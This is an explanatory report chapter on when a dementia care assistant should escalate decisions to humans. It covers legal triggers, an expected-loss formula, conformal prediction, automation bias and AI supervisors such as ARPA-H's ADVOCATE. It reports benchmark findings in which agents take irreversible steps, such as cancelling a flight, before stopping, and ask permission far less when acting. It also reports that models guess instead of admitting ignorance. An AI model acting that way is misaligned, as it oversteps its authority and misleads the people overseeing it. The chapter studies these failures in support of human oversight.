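A block is defensible only if Maria can't understand the danger even with help, the danger is serious, and someone with legal authority over her contacts asks for it. Seven business days is a sensible maximum, because many American guardians can block contact for no longer than that. The software should not renew the block automatically, since a chain of short blocks would amount to a permanent ban. During the block, the software should tell the friend that the call can't be connected, and never that Maria doesn't want to talk. If the daughter wants a longer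 block, she can take her evidence to a court, where the friend can answer it and somebody can ask Maria what she wants.

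## When a human must decide, and which human

A court, not Maria's assistant, should decide whether to keep her friend away for longer than a few days. Many smaller decisions also need a human. *Escalation* means that the system stops and passes a decision to a named person. Sometimes the system must escalate, however accurate it is, because that person has the right to decide. In other cases it should escalate only if a mistake is likely and serious enough to justify interrupting somebody.

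### Triggers that apply whatever the odds

The assistant should bring in a human in five situations, even if it is almost certainly right. Each requirement follows from the law on who may decide.

- *An override.* Under every doctrine, the choice belongs to Maria or to a person with legal power to decide for her, so the assistant should never act against her present wishes on its own initiative. Often it needn't call anybody, because it can simply do what she asks.
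- *A new restriction on movement or contact.* Article 12 of the UN disability convention requires such measures to be proportionate, brief and open to independent review, and the law limits even a guardian's power over contact. Somebody has to be able to defend the restriction to a reviewer.
- *A decision that the law reserves.* English law lets nobody vote, marry or consent to sex on another adult's behalf, and covert medication requires health professionals and family to decide together. If Maria can't choose a candidate even with help, nobody should fill in her ballot.
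- *A sign that capacity has changed.* The assistant shouldn't make this finding itself, because it may gain authority when Maria loses capacity. Improvement counts too, since she may be able to take decisions back.
- *A request for a human.* Article 12 makes support a right, which means little if she can't get it by asking. "Is there a person there?" should be enough.

Calling an ambulance after a hard fall is compatible with all five, since the call summons a human.

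Developers should write these triggers as explicit rules. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) tested whether AI agents check with their users when they should. When a written policy settled the matter, the three models tested on this point decided correctly 97 to 100 percent of the time. Their few errors with policies in ordinary language were all unnecessary questions. The same models did much worse when they had to work out how much authority they had.

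A rule still fails if the software doesn't detect that it applies. Maria's daughter might type "cut down on distractions in the evening", which sounds like a change to the schedule but would stop the friend's calls. The software should therefore check what a change does, and apply the rule to any setting that stops a phone from ringing or a door from opening, however the request describes it.

### What a mistake would cost

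For everything else, the assistant has to weigh a possible mistake against the trouble of asking. The simpler rule for checking predictions with Maria compared the harm of a mistake with the bother of a question. A fuller version allows for humans who also make mistakes, and for mistakes that somebody can undo:

*ask when (p − q) × L × (1 − r) > k*

Let *p* be the chance that the system is wrong and *q* the chance that the decision is still wrong after a human reviews it. *L* is the loss from a mistake, *r* is the share of that loss that someone can undo, and *k* is the loss from asking, including any delay. If the system acts alone, the expected lasting loss is *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*). If it asks, the expected loss is *q* × *L* × (1 − *r*) + *k*. Asking is therefore better when (*p* − *q*) × *L* × (1 − *r*) is greater than *k*.

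The table applies the rule to three invented cases. One point equals the bother to Maria of answering one short question. In the blood thinner case, she has pushed the tablet away and can't explain what it is for, and the human who decides is her pharmacist.

| Case | *p* | *q* | *L* | *r* | Saved by asking | *k* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haircut moved by a day | 10% | 5% | 10 | 90% | 0.05 | 1 | Move it and tell her |
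| Blood thinner skipped, still safe to take later | 5% | 1% | 2,000 | 90% | 8 | 15 | Wait and offer it again |
| Blood thinner skipped, latest safe hour reached | 5% | 1% | 2,000 | 0% | 80 | 15 | Ring the pharmacist |
| Friend blocked, counted as one missed call | 60% | 10% | 5 | 90% | 0.25 | 1 | Don't ask |
| Friend blocked, counted as three months | 60% | 10% | 300 | 20% | 120 | 1 | Ask Maria |

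The decision about the haircut is easy. For the blood thinner, only *r* changes during the evening, but that change is enough to justify a phone call instead of waiting. Any sign of bleeding would raise both *p* and *L*.

The rule can fail for the blocked caller. Each missed call does little harm, so an assistant that judges calls one at a time will never find it worthwhile to ask a human, and after three months the friend may have given up. The result depends on whether the designer measures the harm from each missed call or the harm to the friendship. This is another reason to make every restriction on contact a fixed trigger for a human decision.

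The rule also handles tired people badly. At nine in the evening, the chance that Maria misunderstands a question (*q*) may exceed the software's chance of error (*p*). *p* − *q* is then negative, and the rule would never let the assistant ask her. The Electric Elves' planner had a similar flaw, since it took decisions away from people who answered slowly. When the question is what Maria wants, a decision should count as correct if it matches the answer she gives with help, and *q* should cover only misunderstandings. If *q* is high, the assistant should ask her a clearer question at breakfast.

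In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related rule. Their software lists possible questions, predicts the possible answers to each, and estimates how much better its final choice would be. It asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking, so it skips any question whose answers would all lead to the same action. They compared it with software that asked a fixed number of questions and software that asked whenever its confidence fell below a set level. The tasks were guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses from doctors' chats, choosing flights and shopping online, among others, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

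A single confidence level works poorly when decisions have different stakes because it ignores those stakes. But Dong and colleagues' method, like the single-level rule, penalizes every question and assigns no value to consulting the user.

### How sure is the software?

The rule is only as good as the estimate of *p*. Asking the model how confident it is may be unreliable, because leading models often answer when they should say they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses on factual questions that it can't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of them and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 55 percent, both at maximum effort. Astra also had the second-highest factual accuracy of the models tested, so high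 accuracy doesn't prevent guessing. Artificial Analysis found lower rates for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 11 percent, and Gemini 4 Argon, at 4 percent.

The spread suggests that guessing depends heavily on how companies train their models. Most tests reward guessing because they give marks for right answers and take none away for wrong ones, as Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out when it launched its own test. A family choosing an assistant should prefer one that says when it doesn't know. But a model that rarely guesses about history may still misjudge what Maria means by "the usual".

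A method called *conformal prediction* relies on the model's track record as well as its stated confidence. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It works like this:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
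3. The developers have already run these two steps on about 400 situations for which they knew the right option, and noted the score it received each time.
4. They set a cut-off that the right option would usually clear. For a 90 percent target, it must clear the cut-off in at least 361 of the 400 situations.
5. In a new situation, the software keeps every option above the cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a human.

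Suppose Maria says "I can't do lunch on Thursday" and the cut-off is 0.2. The model scores moving the lunch at 0.55 and deleting it at 0.35. Both scores are above the cut-off, so the assistant asks her which she means. A system that picked the highest score would have moved the lunch without asking.

KnowNo reached its target success rate even with a model biased toward certain answer letters, because it compensated by asking for help more often. It needed 10 to 24 percent less help than simpler methods but still asked often. In one experiment, a robot arm sorting toy food according to a person's preferences succeeded in 74 percent of trials, against a target of 75 percent and compared with 38 percent without help. It asked at 58 percent of steps and at least once in 92 percent of trials. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) identifies frequent requests for help as a general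 problem when developers demand high reliability. Training models to leave fewer options above the cut-off reduced these requests.

Conformal prediction has limits that matter in Maria's home. Its guarantee is an average over all decisions, so if one decision in 20 concerns medication, software could meet a 95 percent target while getting every medication decision wrong. Each kind of decision therefore needs its own calibration. The guarantee also assumes that the human answers correctly, which sets *q* to zero.

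Finally, new situations have to resemble the old ones. Ren and colleagues imagine a home robot collecting examples from the person it serves. If Maria confirmed four choices a day, collecting 400 would take 100 days, and her dementia might progress in that time. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports experiments in which the standard method could miss its target when the mix of cases changed, and an adapted version did better. The developers should therefore recalibrate after a hospital stay or a new medicine, and the assistant should ask more often until they have.

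Counting past mistakes is simpler, but Maria won't notice every mistake, so a log of her corrections will make *p* look too low. *p* is even harder to estimate for rare events. At the latest safe hour for the blood thinner, the assistant should act alone under the rule only if *p* is below 1.75 percent. Establishing that with reasonable confidence would take about 170 similar refusals without a mistake. No household will have that many, so the designers should assume that *p* is high for rare and serious events.

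### Do agents ask when they should?

Recent tests suggest that AI agents often don't ask a human about missing or unclear information, even when asking is easy. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, after people had removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each. The agents could question a simulated human who knew the answers. With all the facts supplied, four leading models solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks. When they had to notice the gaps and ask, even the best solved fewer than 40 percent. OpenAI's models rarely asked, while Google's asked more on database tasks, but their questions were often vague.

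Most of the gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work, and an agent may do damage before it finds one. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one where it should stop or ask. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs. Some agents took an irreversible step and only then said that they couldn't continue. For example, an agent might cancel a traveller's flight before discovering that it had no replacement to book. Maria's assistant could make the same mistake by giving up the Monday clinic appointment before the Thursday one is certain.

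Pochampally compared how often ten models asked permission when judging a proposed action and when doing the task with tools. All ten asked less when they acted, and in the most extreme case the rate fell from 47.5 percent to 4.2 percent. The models acted less readily when an action was irreversible, but most were almost unaffected by whether other people would see the result, which is worrying in an assistant that might tell relatives about Maria's will. The scenarios were short and invented, and the two settings differed in several ways, so the test doesn't explain the drop. It does show that an agent's stated intentions are poor evidence of how it will act.

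Companies have released stronger models since these tests, but those models may not be better at asking questions, because Liu and colleagues found that the ability to hold back was largely separate from the ability to complete tasks. Training can help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of work to the other.

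### Choosing the human

The assistant should normally ask Maria first. After that, whom it should ask depends on what the question is about, so no fixed order suits every case.

| Question | Start with | If she can't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| When to have the check-up | Maria | Her supporter, to help her choose; then an attorney whose power covers the decision |
| What to do about a refused blood thinner | Maria | Her pharmacist or prescriber for the risk; an attorney for health care if somebody must decide for her |
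| Whether she has capacity | Maria, with help to understand | A doctor or another qualified assessor with no stake in the result |
| Whether to block her friend | Maria | An attorney whose power covers contact, or an independent advocate if the attorney asked for the block; a court if they disagree |
| Whether a caregiver is mistreating her | Maria, in private | An independent advocate or the public body that investigates abuse |

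Knowledge and authority often belong to different people. The pharmacist knows what a missed dose could do but can't consent for Maria. Her friend may understand her best but have no legal power. The assistant may need facts from one person and a decision from another, and it should tell each person which it is asking for.

Escalating a decision also discloses information about Maria. The pharmacist needs to hear about the missed tablet and any bleeding, but not about Maria's quarrel with her daughter. Before contacting anyone, the assistant should tell Maria whom it will ask and what it will say, unless the delay would be dangerous.

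Choosing the right human is hardest when the caregiver is the problem. An alert about the daughter shouldn't go to her or to anyone who depends on her, such as a care worker she employs. It also shouldn't go to the company's customer service if she is the customer. Maria should name another recipient while she can, ideally somebody outside the family, and nobody should be able to change that name without both Maria and the recipient being told. Suspicion about one kind of decision doesn't disqualify the daughter from all the others, and she may still be the best person to ask about a taxi.

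Some people have nobody to name. In England, public bodies must appoint an *independent mental capacity advocate* when someone who lacks capacity faces serious medical treatment or a long-term move into care and has no suitable relative or friend to consult. They may also appoint one when investigating abuse, even if relatives are involved. The advocate finds out what the person wants and can challenge the decision, but doesn't make it. Software can alert the public body and explain the service to Maria, but it can't appoint the advocate.

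Software could also misread an ordinary family argument as abuse, and an accusation would be hard to take back. Unless Maria seems to be in immediate danger, the assistant should report what happened, such as "her daughter blocked this number on Tuesday without telling her", and let a person who can talk to both of them judge whether it was abuse.

### While nobody answers

People may be asleep, at work or on holiday when a question arises. For each kind of decision, designers therefore have to choose a *holding action* that keeps Maria safe and her options open until somebody replies. The assistant shouldn't gain authority just because nobody answered its messages.

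For the check-up and the friend's calls, the holding action is to keep Maria's existing arrangements. The dispenser should likewise keep releasing medicines as prescribed. But if Maria may be bleeding, either continuing or stopping the blood thinner could be dangerous. Her prescriber needs to write the holding action for that case in advance, and it should include an urgent medical number that somebody always answers.

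The assistant must balance speed and privacy when deciding whom to contact and in what order. Suppose three people could help, and each has a 50 percent chance of replying within 15 minutes. Contacting all three at once gives an 87.5 percent chance of a reply in that time, but all three learn about the problem. Contacting them one at a time could take 45 minutes to reach the same chance, but half the time only one person needs to know. The assistant should contact everyone at once about a medical emergency and one person at a time about a private matter.

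Each request needs a time limit based on how much harm waiting could do. If no one answers before it expires, the assistant should ask the next person rather than message the same one again. Meanwhile, Maria should be able to see which requests are pending and who has been asked, because she may want to decide herself.

A holding action can last too long. If the assistant pauses a food delivery on Friday and nobody replies, the dependent person may run out of food by Sunday. Every pause should therefore have an end date and a safe default that takes effect if nobody has replied by then.

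### Does review catch mistakes?

A human reviewer protects Maria only if they notice when the software is wrong. People tend to follow a machine's recommendation, which is known as *automation bias*. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for breast scans, supposedly from an AI, and made some of them wrong on purpose. Very experienced radiologists chose the right rating for 82 percent of scans when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80 and 20 percent.

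If trained specialists are this easily led, a tired daughter looking at her phone will probably do no better. In the rule, automation bias raises *q*. Suppose the assistant is wrong in five cases out of 100. A pharmacist who examines each case afresh might catch four of the five errors, leaving *q* at 1 percent. A pharmacist who only glances at the recommendation might catch two, leaving *q* at 3 percent and halving the benefit of asking the pharmacist.

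Too many warnings cause the opposite failure. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians dismissed between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied outpatient prescribing and judged about half of the dismissals to be appropriate. But clinicians who dismiss warnings all day can easily dismiss one that matters.

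Alarms in people's homes have the same problem. Bagalà and colleagues (2012) tested 13 methods of detecting falls from a wearable motion sensor. Over a day of ordinary life for three people prone to falling, the methods produced between three and 85 false alarms. At three a day, someone who falls twice a year would set off about 550 false alarms for each real fall. Newer devices are probably much better, but even one false alarm a week would mean 26 for each fall.

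Asking a human more often can therefore protect people less. Suppose ten serious problems occur in a month among the people a nurse looks after. A less sensitive setting flags eight of them, and the nurse acts on 90 percent of those, so about seven people get help. A more sensitive setting flags all ten but sends ten times as many alerts, and the nurse acts on only 60 percent of the ten, so six people get help. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that *k* should include the attention each alert takes from the others.

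Several changes would make review more than a formality:

- The reviewer sees the facts and gives an answer before seeing the software's recommendation.
- The reviewer gets some information from another source, usually by talking to Maria, and doesn't rely only on what the software gathered, as the doctors in Utah's prescription pilot did.
- The service occasionally adds test cases with a wrong recommendation and counts how many the reviewer catches, which gives an estimate of *q*.
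- The reviewer has the time and the power to say no.

Talking to Maria is the most valuable of these because it can reveal mistakes that don't appear in the records. It is also the slowest, so if a service makes every caregiver review dozens of minor decisions, caregivers will soon stop talking to her.

### Can a machine be the reviewer?

An AI supervisor can read every log at any hour without getting bored. The largest public attempt to use one is ADVOCATE, the US programme for heart-disease agents. The American Hospital Association (2026) reported that the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) launched it in January, with agents that would schedule appointments and write and modify prescriptions. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* adds that the agents should adjust medication, diet and exercise autonomously, while a supervisory AI monitors them after hospitals and clinics start using them.

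ARPA-H has since chosen the teams for the four-year, $62.7 million programme. Three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, will build agents for people with heart failure. Stanford University will build the supervisor, in which an inexpensive filter looks for unusual cases, a set of rules screens them, and a more powerful AI agent then investigates and gives its reasons in writing for each claim. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently evaluate the results, and Kaiser Permanente plans randomised trials. The three companies must apply to the Food and Drug Administration for authorisation within 24 months of their contracts.

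Two of the companies don't leave clinical decisions to a language model. Updoc checks every proposed action against rules that clinicians wrote. Atman's language model talks to patients and reads records, but a separate engine with more than 9,000 explicit criteria makes the decisions, according to *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026). Both designs fit Pochampally's finding that models are far more reliable with written rules. They also let a doctor see what the system checked before it changed a dose.

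Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports that ADVOCATE's manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, expects the supervisor to be the harder part to build. In the same article, the head of the American Medical Association warned that autonomous heart care without clear oversight by doctors raises serious safety concerns. The programme has not yet produced evidence on either point because the contracts are only a few months old.

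Supervision catches fewer mistakes when the supervisor and the agent tend to make the same ones. Suppose the agent is wrong in four cases out of 100 and the supervisor misses one mistake in ten. If their errors are unrelated, 0.4 mistakes per 100 cases get through. But if half of the agent's mistakes come from something missing in the records, such as a fainting spell that Maria forgot to mention, a supervisor reading the same records misses all of these. Then 2.2 mistakes get through, more than five times as many. Stanford's three stages could make this worse, because a case that the first filter classes as ordinary may never reach the later ones.

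It helps to have different developers build the agent and the supervisor. Under ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, teams could compete to build both if the two proposals were technically independent, but different organisations won. Models from separate teams can still be trained on similar data and read the same medical record, so a short phone call to Maria would probably add more than a third model.

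A machine supervisor could still be useful for decisions that depend on expected loss. It could discard repeated alarms before they reach a nurse, detect that a dose has changed twice in a week, or delay an action until the pharmacist is awake. Humans should also review a random sample of the cases it lets through, because otherwise nobody would learn what it misses.

A supervising program can't take the human's place for the five fixed triggers, because they depend on who may decide, and a second program has no more legal authority than the first. If Maria's daughter asks the assistant to lock the front door, the supervising program's agreement doesn't make locking it any more lawful. In Maria's home, the supervising program should be able to stop or delay the assistant's actions and call a person, but not approve anything the assistant may not do alone.
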